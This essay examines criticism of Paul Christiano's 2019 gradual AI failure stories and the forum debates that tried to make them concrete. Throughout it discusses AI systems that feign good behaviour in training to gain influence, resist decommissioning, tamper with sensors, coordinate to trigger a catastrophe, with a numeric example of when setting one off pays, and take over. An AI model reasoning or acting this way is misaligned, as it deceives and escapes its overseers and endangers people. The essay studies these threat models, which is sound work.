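# Criticism of vagueness in gradual AI failure stories, and the attempts to make them concrete

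## The 2019 account of gradual failure and what a concrete version would have to say

Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence tell two broad kinds of story about how it could end in catastrophe. In a takeover story, one or more AI systems deliberately seize power from humans, usually quickly. In a gradual failure story, humans lose control of the future bit by bit, without any single seizure of power. Much of the debate about gradual failure goes back to *What failure looks like*, a short post that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, published on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. Part I is the gradual story, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", so people also call such accounts "whimper" stories. Part II ends in a sudden breakdown, the "bang". Many readers admired the post but found it thin on detail, and Christiano published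 a fuller story in April 2021.

### Alignment, proxies and two ways for training to miss

Christiano offers both parts as a picture of what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. An AI system is intent aligned when it is trying to do what its operators want. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives the example of an assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because the definition concerns motive rather than knowledge or skill. Christiano also calls the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody knows quite what "trying" means for a machine. When the podcast host Daniel Filan asked why a misaligned AI would be so much worse than a bad employee, Christiano accepted the comparison but described ten bad employees for every human being (Filan, 2021).

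A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Reported crime is a proxy for safety, and sometimes a poor one. AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a systemic breakdown of internal controls* (July 2026) described an inspector general's review of a decade of police data in the US capital. The inspector found that the department's controls on its crime figures had broken down, but reported no fraud or intent. In December 2025, according to Newsday, a Republican-led congressional committee had made the harsher charge that the police chief pressed subordinates to push the numbers down. On either account, the figures could improve without the streets getting safer. This general pattern is called Goodhart's law. According to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), people can use a metric to improve a system up to a point, after which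 pushing harder on the metric achieves nothing or does damage.

Machine learning uses proxies from the start, because developers have to give the training process a target it can score. Outer alignment is the match between that target and what people want. A delivery firm has an outer alignment problem if it trains its route planner only to save time but also wants its drivers to keep to the speed limit. Inner alignment is the match between the target and what the trained system ends up pursuing. The standard definitions come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, who illustrate the inner problem with a maze. Developers reward a system for reaching doors, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the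 system may then head for the objects. Humans are a more familiar example, since evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet many decide not to have children.

### From useful proxy to lost control

Part I contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether Alice would bring about the sort of society he wants. You can persuade Bob by trying many approaches and keeping whatever works, since the result is easy to measure and arrives soon. Trial and error won't work for the second goal, because there is no quick way to measure progress. Christiano argues that institutions already favour measurable goals and that machine learning will widen the gap, by letting people search through enormous numbers of strategies for whatever raises a measured score.

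In the LessWrong comments on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make this problem worse, since human organisations have always pursued easily measured goals. He added that a system with general intelligence should be able to handle hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano replied that "machine learning" largely refers to techniques of trying many things and doing more of what works, but conceded that AI need not be biased towards measurable goals. Part I is therefore a forecast about one way of building AI systems, and it weakens if developers find another.

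At first the proxies work. A company's profits roughly track the value it gives its customers, and a police force that reduces complaints is mostly doing something right. Then the easy honest gains run out, and the easiest remaining ways to raise each number are ones nobody intended. In Christiano's telling, profit comes to depend on manipulating customers, capturing regulators and eventually outright theft. Police forces keep up the public's sense of security by hiding their failures and pressuring people who complain. Legislators pass laws designed to look like solutions, and eventually keeping up that appearance depends on weakening everyone's ability to see the problems. Investors still own shares on paper and try to use the proceeds to affect the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they have had an effect. Two years later, Christiano described a similar situation to Filan,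 in which a very rich person issues instructions, nothing much happens, and the person can never find out who to hold responsible.

This would not be a catastrophe if people could keep repairing the proxies. For a while they do, by noticing abuses, choosing better measures and adding restrictions. The crucial step in Part I is that the repair work becomes too complicated for human reasoning. Repairs then also have to proceed by trial and error, which requires an easily measured target, so they have the same problem as the proxies they were meant to fix. Large-scale reform now meets resistance from what Christiano calls "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

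There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense a problem and back populist reforms that don't address it. A state that does slow things down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree, because people are getting richer for a time and the forces at work look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Part I ends with present human values surviving as one fairly weak influence among many.

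### Influence-seeking systems and the older picture

Christiano said in the comments that the only problem in Part I is specifying goals, which is roughly outer alignment. Part II concerns inner alignment. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an influence-seeking system scores well because behaving well in training is a good way to gain power later. The score therefore can't distinguish it from a system that simply does its job. Tests for trustworthiness have the same problem because they favour systems that are good at seeming trustworthy. Christiano doesn't think the boundary between the two parts is clean, since from outside, a system whose proxy has failed completely can look much like one that never pursued the proxy.

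At first, the influence-seeking systems make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly: an automated company steals money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists decommissioning. People fix these small failures, and if they do it well, they may see no medium-sized failures to warn them of a larger one. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off such a failure, and afterwards the influence-seeking systems are still there and too capable to remove. Christiano also allows for a quieter version, in which military leaders discover that their orders have no effect.

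The older picture centres on one AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the decisive event the "treacherous turn" in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike without warning. Bostrom's scenario also has a gradual stretch, in which self-driving trucks crash, military drones kill innocent people, the machines improve, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. But the trucks and drones are background to the loss of control, which happens when one research group lets one system out of its test environment. In Christiano's version, the systems that matter are those already at work in companies, ministries and armies. One commenter, Zack Davis, described Part II as the same treacherous turn happening "piecemeal across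 Society", but Part I has no such turn.

Which picture fits better depends partly on how fast takeoff is, meaning the period in which AI goes from economically important to far beyond human ability. Christiano assumes a takeoff slow enough for businesses and governments to deploy AI widely first. He grants that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the old image, with the trouble confined to a single laboratory. A slow takeoff also makes a multipolar world more likely, in which there are many powerful actors or AI systems and none is dominant.

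### Vague, uncertain, abstract

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah found the stories compelling but called the post "light on concrete details". He could have meant several things, only some of which are faults.

According to Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a proposition is vague when nothing settles whether the speaker would say it allows or excludes some possible states of the world, because the speaker's own usage is unsettled and not because the listener is ignorant. The end of Part I is a clear example, where humans lose "any real ability to influence our society's trajectory". If a country's voters still set tax rates and school curricula but could not slow the automation of the army, a reader could know every fact about the country and still not know whether it had reached that point.

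Uncertainty and abstraction are both different from vagueness. Christiano asks how often training will produce influence-seeking systems and answers "I don't know", but the question is clear. His worry in Part II is abstract, since he says it holds whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or is spread over an economy of interacting agents. That leaves out a great deal, but a claim can cover many cases and still be exact, just as the term "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases.

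An explanation can be exact without giving particulars, as the greenhouse effect example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) shows. Sunlight arrives mostly as visible and ultraviolet radiation and passes through the atmosphere. The Earth sends energy back mainly as infrared, which certain gases absorb, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. The explanation contains no dates or names of polluters, yet it would be false if those gases let infrared through. The same entry allows for mechanisms that work only by chance or only some of the time, so a gradual failure story can be probabilistic and still exact. A purely "phenomenal" model falls short because it gives the inputs and outputs but leaves out what happens between them. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic virtue explains nothing, and a story that went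 straight from "people deploy AI everywhere" to "people lose control" would explain about as little. Part I does better, since it describes a repair process and gives a reason for the repairs to fail.

Christiano has an answer to demands for more detail: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." This is right as a matter of probability, since every added detail can only lower the chance that the whole account is true. If a general story had a one in five chance of coming true, and a one in twenty chance of starting in a particular country if it did, the version set in that country would have a one in a hundred chance. That is a good reason to leave out countries and years, but a weaker reason to leave out the steps that lead to failure. Specifying a step also makes the account somewhat less likely, but without it readers have nothing to check and policymakers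 have nowhere to intervene.

### Six questions

A test of concreteness should therefore ask for the working parts of a story and tolerate missing names. Six questions do this reasonably well:

1. Who acts? Which kinds of system, company or official bring about the loss of control?
2. By what steps does each stage lead to the next?
3. Why is it irreversible? Something has to produce lock-in, a bad state of the world becoming practically permanent.
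4. How does it end, above all for the people alive at the time?
5. When does it happen, or at least in what order and how fast?
6. What would count against it?

General answers are acceptable, such as "whichever firms run automated police forces" for the opening question, or a range of years with a probability attached for timing.

Christiano writes of the effort to make citizens feel safe, "Eventually this will be driven by creating a false sense of security", along with concealing failures, stifling complaints and coercing citizens. The steps are fairly clear, because the target consists of complaints and reported feelings, and deception is an easy way to hit it. The actor is law enforcement, which might mean a police chief, a supplier's software or a fully automated force, and each would call for a different remedy. The sentence gives no reason why a mayor couldn't order an outside review,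 as Washington's mayor did. It gives no timing beyond "eventually" and doesn't cover what happens to citizens after they are coerced. The sixth question is the hardest to answer from this sentence, because falling complaints would fit a safer city and a deceived one equally well. Residents would need an independent record, such as hospital admissions for assault, and would have to trust that nobody had manipulated that number too.

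## Which systems fail, and what sets off the failure

Part II is even less clear about who acts. Some time between spring 2020 and spring 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo reread *What failure looks like* to quote the examples of influence-seeking systems he remembered in it, but found it "all very vague". He singled out its account of how the final breakdown starts. A local shock sends a few automated systems "off the rails", their failure makes the shock worse, and more systems then meet conditions unlike those of their training and fail too. Ngo complained that this didn't constrain his expectations about what the systems would be doing, or distinguish recoverable shocks from irrecoverable ones. He asked whether AIs would have to control armies before a breakdown became irrecoverable, or whether basic infrastructure would be enough, and how well they would have to cooperate to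 stop people from targeting them one at a time. He ended by lowering the probability he gave the scenario.

### Malfunction or revolt

"Off the rails" could describe two very different events. A trading program might sell everything it holds because the market is unlike any in its training. It isn't trying to harm anyone, and its part in the crisis ends when someone switches it off. An influence-seeking system might instead choose the crisis as the time to stop cooperating. Christiano seems to have both in mind. He writes that influence-seeking systems change their behaviour once society can no longer recover, because they now care more about what they will control afterwards than about playing along with existing institutions. A few lines later, he describes systems that fail simply because conditions have changed, and people who fail because they are afraid.

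Ben Pace of LessWrong summarised the post and its comments in *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (2020). He leaned towards describing the failure as a revolt, and gave Part II the heading "Failure by enemy action". One commenter objected that this was misleading, since Christiano worries about people training misaligned systems by accident, and such a system needn't hate anyone. Pace answered that accident and adversarial action were "sort of the same thing in this case", because the accident was building agents with their own goals. That explains where the systems come from, but not what they do during the breakdown.

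The difference affects whether people can recover. If the systems have only malfunctioned, people can repair or replace them, as engineers restore a power grid after a blackout, though the damage in the meantime might be terrible. In Christiano's scenario, the influence-seeking systems outlast the breakdown, which he considers the key difference from an ordinary accident. The most natural reading of his account is that malfunctions cause the disorder and influence-seeking systems make it permanent, but he doesn't say so explicitly.

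Christiano did later supply the sort of example Ngo had looked for. Four years after the post, a reader named Erich Grunewald wrote that the argument for influence-seeking sounded circular, since training should select for behaviour that raises the score, whether or not it increases the system's influence. Christiano asked him to imagine a competent system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that it has to score well in training to get its paperclips, so it would score well and training would keep it.

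John Maxwell had earlier objected by pointing to an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but the score rewarded picking up power-ups, so it collected those instead. Maxwell asked why, if AI systems hide their real goals to gain influence, the boat didn't finish its races so that people would keep the game running. Christiano replied that he was mainly worried about training hitting on systems that already seek influence, rather than systems that come to seek it as a means to a badly specified goal. The boat is therefore a poor model of the systems in Part II, because it failed in full view, while a system like the one that wants paperclips would finish every race.

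### Armies, power grids and recoverable shocks

Christiano had partly answered the question about armies before Ngo asked it. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that Christiano's mild phrasing led readers to miss the robot armies in his scenarios. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II and said he counted control of the military as a central example of "influence". But he thought it "doesn't really matter whether there is a literal robot army". He expected failure soon after it became possible, well before machines could beat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways for things to go wrong. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, could imagine a takeover that worked mostly through persuasion, with humans doing most of any fighting.

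AI control of armies would be enough for an irrecoverable failure, but Christiano doesn't think it is necessary. He says less about infrastructure, but he doubts that "unaided humans" could withstand a cascade of failures unless they had first made a large and expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines. This suggests that dependence, like force, could make a failure irrecoverable. If automated systems run a country's food distribution, its government may be unable to switch them off even if it commands every soldier.

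Christiano thinks an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably happen during a crisis such as a war, because "that would be the first moment that recovery is impossible". A society's ability to recover declines slowly as it automates, but it also drops sharply in any crisis. A hospital could perhaps go back to paper records for a week in a normal year, but not in the week after an earthquake. If the slow decline continues, the society will first become unable to recover during one of these crises.

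This is a better account of the trigger than Ngo gave Christiano credit for, but it doesn't identify the point of no return. A shock is irrecoverable if it leaves behind influence-seeking systems that people can't remove, which is close to saying that people can't recover from it. Applying the idea to a real country would require knowing something like which essential services people could run without AI, and for how long. Ngo's complaint about recoverable shocks therefore still holds, and nobody replied to it in the comments.

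### Why a system with much to lose would join in

Ngo had raised the problem of cooperation in an earlier exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong. The influence-seeking systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so Ngo expected them to police one another and strengthen the safeguards. He compared them to today's world leaders. The world might already be unable to recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. The leaders would need strong ways to coordinate and to make commitments that would hold even after the catastrophe.

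Dai wasn't sure of the answer either, but he suggested why a system might prefer a catastrophe. It may predict that people will eventually organise and take back their lost influence, in which case it would lose by waiting. It may also expect to gain from the disorder, either because it can seize human property or because desperate people will give it more power to deal with the emergency.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system controls 4% of the world's resources. A breakdown would give it a one in ten chance of controlling 30% and otherwise leave it with nothing. That averages 3%, so the system does better by waiting. Now suppose it also sees a 50% chance that people will strip it of everything if it waits. Waiting is then worth only 2% on average, and setting off a breakdown looks better. A system that started with 10% would still wait, as Ngo expected of the systems with most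 to lose, because waiting would be worth 5%. The example implies that a serious human campaign to regain control could itself set off the breakdown.

Dai also denied that the systems would need especially strong coordination. He pointed to the Warlord Era in China, when many military commanders became warlords in what he called a correlated "military commander failure". He thought most leaders today, especially in rich democracies, refrain from coups because they couldn't do anything afterwards that they would prefer to exercising the power they already have.

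The Chinese case is good evidence that a breakdown can spread without a conspiracy, but weaker evidence that the result would be permanent. The warlords fought one another, and by 1928 a Nationalist army had reunited the country, at least in name. If AI systems also fought one another, people might be able to deal with them separately, a possibility Ngo later asked about. But the Nationalists had their own army, and people who relied on AI for their weapons and supplies might have nothing to fight with.

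Ngo replied that the key issue was whether enough influence-seeking systems could coordinate to cause a catastrophe, and gain from it, despite opposition from other systems. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Christiano's post could describe either a world with ten thousand automated firms or one with five automated states, and the forecast depends heavily on which is right.

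Dai then asked whether Ngo didn't expect the systems to cross that threshold eventually if alignment remained unsolved. The main alternative he could see was that they would hold back because they expected to inherit most of the universe anyway, which he considered almost as bad. Ngo said that they probably would cross it, though he was "pretty uncertain", and that he was mostly questioning whether things would turn out badly "this way". He said it depended on messy details such as whether attack is easier than defence, what proportion of powerful systems are mostly aligned, what rules the systems set up among themselves, and whether they are risk-neutral. A risk-neutral system goes by the average outcome, as in the example above, while a more cautious one would turn the gamble down.

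Another commenter, niplav, described Part II as a "collective treacherous turn" by systems of quite different intelligence, and thought this made the timing difficult. Each system has a reason to move before the others, but an early move also warns people that something is wrong. Even so, niplav thought Part II held up well, partly because AI systems might cooperate by merging their utility functions, which means combining their goals into one they all pursue. Dai had made a similar suggestion about AI-run economies. No group of warlords or heads of government can do this, so if AIs can, both historical comparisons understate how well they would cooperate. Nobody in the discussion showed that they could, and Pace's summary left open whether the systems would cooperate or fight.

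### The narrow-AI reading of Part I

In January 2021 Ngo published an essay about the dangers of narrow, non-agentic AI. A narrow system handles one kind of task, such as recommending videos, and a non-agentic one doesn't plan and act in pursuit of goals. Ngo read Part I as a story about such systems and was highly sceptical of it.

His main reason was that exceptional claims need equally exceptional evidence, and so far there was only half a blog post and one follow-up investigation. He also challenged the argument step by step, first doubting that narrow systems could do what Christiano describes. Developers can't easily train a system to know which kinds of extortion will lead to an arrest several months later, because the feedback comes too late. A police AI that kept surveys and studies from revealing its failures, despite creative human opposition, would need reasoning roughly as broad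 as a person's. That would make it a general, goal-directed AI that had escaped its makers' control, which is the older worry. Such an AI should also be easier to train to pursue vague goals, since people can follow quite loose instructions.

Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to draw any such distinction, and that the systems in Part I understand the world in as much detail as those in Part II. The people choosing between systems are the ones who proceed by trial and error, judging by results because they don't understand how the systems work. Ngo accepted the correction and told Christiano that he was now much more sympathetic to the argument. He removed the section from the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his essay and left it up on the Alignment Forum with a note that he no longer fully endorsed it. Pace's summary now has a warning in the comments that the systems in Part I are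 "NOT 'narrow' or 'non-agentic'".

Others besides Ngo read Part I this way. More than a year earlier, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) had restated it as a story about "special-purpose AI" becoming more powerful. In the comments on the original post, Donald Hobson imagined systems that learn by trial and error within fixed limits. In his example, a traffic-light controller makes people drive in circles so that they don't count as part of a jam, but its learning never leads it to hack into another city's lights. Hobson concluded that such systems would be about as dangerous as modern capitalism.

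Several readers mistook the systems in Part I for narrow ones, and Christiano's writing probably contributed to this. He introduces systems with "a detailed understanding of the world" only in Part II, and in Part I he contrasts human thinking with reasoning "honed by trial-and-error", which sounds like a description of how the systems operate. But he never calls them narrow, and his examples suggest that they aren't, since a video recommender could hardly capture a regulator. Ngo noticed that the examples didn't fit the systems he had in mind. He took this as a flaw in Christiano's argument, but it was also a sign that Ngo might have the wrong systems in mind.

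This was more an omission than vagueness, because Christiano knew what he meant and could state it as soon as somebody asked. Without that detail, readers had assumed he meant something like the AI they already knew.

The conversation did reveal a more serious gap in the explanation of how systems get from short tasks to long ones. Ngo pointed out that reducing reported crime over a hundred minutes has very little to do with reducing it over a year. Since developers can't run millions of year-long trials, he expected them to train AIs to follow instructions in general, and such AIs would have no particular tendency to pursue easily measured goals. He also thought people could examine a deployed system far more thoroughly than each piece of training data, because whole academic disciplines could study its effects. In his view, the system wouldn't have learned to fool those checks if it had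 never been trained against them.

Christiano expected less of a gap between training and later checks. He thought people could realistically collect ten thousand past examples of year-long plans to train on. He also saw several ways short-term habits could extend over longer periods. For instance, a system could gather money and other flexible forms of influence today and make a new plan tomorrow. An AI that had learned to do whatever people would rate highly might also look exactly like one that had learned to do what they meant, even over long periods. He agreed that his original post had glossed over all this. This omission matters much more than the word "narrow", because Part I depends on capable systems continuing to pursue the measured target when they could have learned to pursue the intended one.

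### What unlikely detail can excuse

Christiano's line about precise visions of catastrophe comes at the end of Part II, just after he mentions "bloodless revolutions" in which influence-seeking systems operate legally or through manipulation and deception. He concludes that if powerful machine learning routinely produces such systems and people can't select against them, things probably won't go well. This claim covers many routes to disaster and doesn't depend on any particular one.

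That defence works as long as the routes are independent enough. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a 3% chance each give a 30% chance of catastrophe, even though every one is unlikely. But if none of the ten can succeed unless AI systems fail to stop one another, and there is only a 10% chance of that, then the routes together can't add up to more than 10%, however many someone lists. Anything that every route requires is part of the mechanism, and leaving it out hides how likely the routes are as a group.

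By this test, Christiano can reasonably leave some of Ngo's questions open, such as whether the shock is a war or an earthquake and whether AIs control tanks or power stations, because the answers vary from route to route. But he has to explain what makes a failure irrecoverable, since every route has to end in one. Cooperation among AIs is nearly as central. Dai's warlord example suggests that it could be quite loose, but any version with many AI systems needs some reason why those that would lose from a breakdown don't prevent it.

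There are other good reasons to keep a story general. Dai worried that readers would remember a vivid account of one risk and come to think it was the main or only one. Christiano told him that he wanted to show failure under something like "business as usual", so that people could separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about aggravating factors such as war or a fast takeoff. These reasons justify leaving out vivid detail, but not leaving out what makes the failure irrecoverable.

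An abstract story can still be useful, as Rohin Shah's praise for this one shows. He nominated the post for the 2019 Review, in which LessWrong users look back at a year's posts and vote on them. He found its abstract stories "much more compelling" as descriptions of the future than the usual stories, which he thought describe a world that buries its head in the sand. He had doubts about Part I, because AI might also strengthen human reasoning, but he singled out Part II as a good abstract description of the type of scenario he was trying to avert.

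Shah therefore most admired the part that Ngo had rated lower, but they were using it for different purposes. Knowing that training could produce influence-seeking systems that tests might not catch may be enough to decide what to work on, but estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires knowing how those systems would overcome people and one another. Ngo was right to lower his credence in the cascade he quoted. His questions weaken Christiano's broader conditional claim less, because Ngo himself thought that influence-seeking systems would probably be able to cause a catastrophe eventually if alignment remained unsolved.

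Christiano was willing to keep adding detail even though it makes a story less probable. When he published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), he called it "the most recent entry in a long journey of gradually-improving stories" and said he wanted to keep poking at the parts that didn't make sense.

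## What happens to people at the end

The ending was one part that needed more work. Christiano never mentions anyone dying in *What failure looks like*. In Part I, people "really will be getting richer for a while", but companies also turn to extortion and the police coerce citizens. Christiano doesn't say how life turns out on balance. The last sentence of Part I begins "By the time we spread through the stars", which suggests that humans are still around and doing fairly well. Part II ends with "lots of obvious destruction" and a group of powerful systems that people probably can't get rid of. Christiano doesn't say how many people survive the destruction, or how the systems treat them afterwards.

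### The Vox article and the robot armies

Carl Shulman, who had criticized *What failure looks like* in its comments for leaving out robot armies, thought phrasing like Christiano's "systematically misleads readers" about how such scenarios end. He wrote that by that stage every effective army would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have force that people couldn't overcome. The systems would take what humans owned, and eventually people would be unable to fight back even if they all united.

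Shulman's example was a Vox article about the post, which he attributed to the journalist Dylan Matthews. Matthews told readers that Part I didn't quite involve extinction: "It envisions human irrelevance, as we become agents of machines we created." In his version of Part II, people rely on systems that fail, society breaks down, and the machines that caused the trouble are "still giving advice that some of us will listen to". Shulman had a much worse outcome in mind, in which AI systems would seize the means of production and use the universe for their own purposes over human objections, or kill everyone alive. He added that they might destroy people's brains to scan them for information, then keep the scanned minds in poor living conditions.

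Much of the confusion came from the word "influence". Matthews illustrated it with a start-up founder who has to win over investors and engineers, and with people who need support in Congress to pass a law. He concluded that machine learning would produce programs that are very good at influencing people. Shulman took the word to mean something closer to natural selection. Systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so they spread unless people remove them, and they come into conflict with humans whenever conflict benefits them. Christiano confirmed that this was what he meant. He admitted that "influence" probably gave people the wrong idea and said he should change it, but the post still uses it throughout. He preferred it to "power", which he thought was more likely to start a debate about what power is.

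Christiano found a related mistake in the article, where Matthews had written that as a system's incentive to expand its influence grows, it gets worse at its intended goal, which makes some terrible failure more likely. That would make the system a bad tool, but Christiano worried that influence-seeking systems would eventually be in conflict with humans and much more capable than them.

He thought the article was "closer to the mark" on Part I, which also suited its narrative better because "Part II really is more like Terminator". He couldn't tell whether Matthews's narrative came from misunderstanding Part II, or whether Matthews had described Part II in a way that fit a narrative he already had.

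Matthews summarizes Part I fairly. His summary of Part II is harder to defend, because Christiano writes there that "humans totally lose control", which is much worse than taking bad advice from persuasive machines. But Christiano doesn't make clear in Part II whether most people live or die, so the misreading wasn't entirely Matthews's fault.

Christiano avoided dwelling on armies because readers who think the danger is a robot army able to defeat a united humanity may conclude that unity and political stability would solve the problem. He thought these would only buy time. Shulman accepted that AI systems could win by other means, and could win sooner against a divided humanity. But he replied that AI ends up "controlling the means of coercive force" either way, and that saying so helps people understand the result. He suggested that Christiano had focused on how the world gets onto a bad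 path and neglected to make clear where it leads. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state, and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, but he stood by his line about military leaders who give an order and find it ignored.

Shulman was right about this. If AI systems control all the effective weapons, people survive only as long as those systems allow it, and readers shouldn't have to work that out from one ignored order. But AI systems could cause extinction without an army. Vanessa Kosoy could imagine a takeover by persuasion in which they eliminate humans only as an "afterthought", once they are in control and have built machines to replace human labour. This could even look like everyone agreeing to voluntary euthanasia, possibly without understanding what they had agreed to. AI systems could also command every army and leave people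 alone. Shulman's complaint therefore covers two separate omissions, who holds military power and whether people survive.

### After the last chance to act

Christiano defended Part I differently. He didn't consider robot armies a short-term concern there, because he thought developers could probably build systems that actually avoid killing people. A simple method would be to train a system to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. He wrote that when Part I goes wrong, those videos still look fine. They don't show anyone being shot, and a viewer would have to understand facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension to see that there is a deep problem.

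Shulman answered by citing Christiano's earlier writing. Christiano had warned that an AI trained to make its sensors show good things could either improve the world or control what the sensors receive, and that controlling the sensors' input would often be much easier. For example, the AI might work with an outside attacker who secretly corrupts a camera. Shulman asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no AI company would build something with this weakness, or whether he only meant that the camera hacking would come before the robot armies.

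Christiano replied that he had been describing the most likely kind of failure, and that the most likely outcome overall was no catastrophe. If people usually succeed, he argued, the realistic failures are near misses. In the typical near miss, people solve enough of the alignment problem to prevent the most overt disasters, such as corrupted sensors and killings, and AI systems help defend them against other AI systems. Most ways of corrupting a sensor would pass through stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI could spot and penalise. He expected these protections to fail eventually, but "quite late".

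"Late" is misleading here, because Christiano was counting in subjective time. If AI systems think and work a hundred times as fast as people do, a protection that fails after fifty years of their work fails after six months on the calendar. Christiano expected catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before the singularity, the point at which AI drives growth and invention far faster than people can follow. He agreed with Shulman that "there is a robot takeover shortly later in objective time". He suggested a delay on the order of a year, depending mostly on how early alignment went wrong.

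This changes Part I a good deal. Most people would take a "slow-rolling catastrophe" to last for decades, and there is no indication in the text that a takeover follows. Christiano conceded that Part I was misleading on this point and called the line about spreading through the stars "the worst offender". He wrote that if a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star to capture its energy) exists in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone really cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. Part I would then be an account of those two years and, by the definition of a gradual failure story, only the gradual beginning of something that ends in a seizure of power.

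He gave three reasons for stopping where he did. Part I covers the last moments when people could have done something to avoid doom, and once robot armies are killing everyone it is far too late. He thought common sense would blame the earlier point when everything got out of control, and that this is partly why people find stories about murderous robots incredible. He also worried that such stories make alignment look too easy. People who picture killer robots tend to ask what objective would stop an AI from killing everyone, which he didn't think was the important or interesting part of specifying an objective. Finally, he wanted to describe the part of the future where his account would be reasonably accurate whatever he believed about the singularity.

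The first two reasons are good ones for somebody deciding what to work on. The third is weaker, because a reader who doesn't expect a singularity will naturally assume the story ends with Part I, in a rich society whose people gradually lose their say. That reader won't picture a takeover a year later or a Dyson sphere.

Christiano came to a similar view in January 2021, in the comments on Richard Ngo's essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. One commenter could believe that AI systems would learn the wrong goals in both of the ways Christiano described, but was less convinced that the whimper would lead to catastrophe. Christiano replied that what happens after the singularity might still be the important thing to talk about, and called leaving it out "an error I made in writing the post". He had skipped it because by then "the damage is irreversibly done" and all the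 high-stakes decisions have been made, but he wrote that it still mattered to people trying to understand what was going on. He also recognised that skipping it had seemed safe only because he already thought a massive acceleration in growth was quite likely, and that the story would justifiably sound very different to anyone who didn't.

Nearly two years after the post was published, the commenter learned that Christiano was making no claims about life after the singularity, and said that not realising this had been part of the confusion. The post made more sense as an account of events up to the singularity.

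Christiano's expectations about what comes next also shifted somewhat. In 2019 he agreed that a robot takeover would follow within about a year. In the 2021 comment he thought the whimper might turn into something abrupt, unless people were too disorganised "to even put up a fight". He considered such disorganisation fairly likely if there was a catastrophe at all. In that case, everything might "look dandy from the human perspective", because people would have permanently lost the ability to perceive or act effectively in the real world, especially away from Earth. His story from that April follows events further than Part I does.

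### Comfort, poverty or extinction

Readers who accepted Part I had meanwhile supplied their own endings. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a 2019 post by the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky, compares Part I to a worry somebody might have had around 1950, at the start of the computer age, that people would forget about love, honour and justice because nobody could reduce them to arithmetic. People didn't forget, and Grue_Slinky wanted to know why AI would be different. One commenter answered that Part I could come true and leave all three intact. When this commenter imagined a version of Part I that never turned into Part II, it was usually a world where "all existing humans lead great lives" but have little control over the future. The commenter thought that world would be better from moment to moment than the present one.

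The same commenter had recently described this picture to about six people, all at least interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They also found Part I convincing, but they pictured a world in which life was worse from moment to moment than it is now. The sample is small and informal, but these were the readers most likely to understand the post, and they disagreed with the commenter about whether it describes people living better or worse than today.

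Another reader in the same comments imagined a third ending, in which automated companies trade, reinvest and quickly come to dominate global business. The companies kill everyone once they are strong enough to profit from it, and several superintelligences then fill the universe with whatever makes money. The process is about as gradual and commercial as the one in Part I, though this reader doubted some of the assumptions it requires, including that AI systems would grow slowly enough for many of them to compete.

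The text gives some support to each of the first two endings, since it describes people getting richer, which suggests comfort, but also theft, manipulation and coercion, which suggest misery. Christiano's later comments favour comfort, at least for a while. He told Ngo that losing influence to automated reasoning was compatible with humans "benefiting enormously", since his concern was relative influence over the very long term. For example, a family could own twice as much as its grandparents did but have less say in what its country does, because AI systems own a thousand times as much.

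By December 2021, Christiano had a fuller but still conditional answer to how things end. Filan asked whether everyone would suddenly die one day, or whether people would be stuck on Earth while AI systems took the rest of the universe. Christiano said it depended partly on the technology and partly on how people responded. He thought that unless people were really careful, AI systems would run most of the militaries that mattered, and humans would be a "tiny minority" that the systems could crush fairly easily. But if the systems wanted paperclips and people left them alone, there might be no fight. Trying to turn them off could lead to violent conflict, or to the systems manipulating people into going along. By default, he expected that people wouldn't make much effort to resist and that the world would gradually go wrong.

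On this account, whether people live or die may depend on whether they resist. Matthews's readers could not have guessed this, and it would matter a great deal to a government deciding what to do. Christiano also left open what happens to people who don't resist. AI systems that don't wish to harm anyone might still want the land, energy and water that people need to live.

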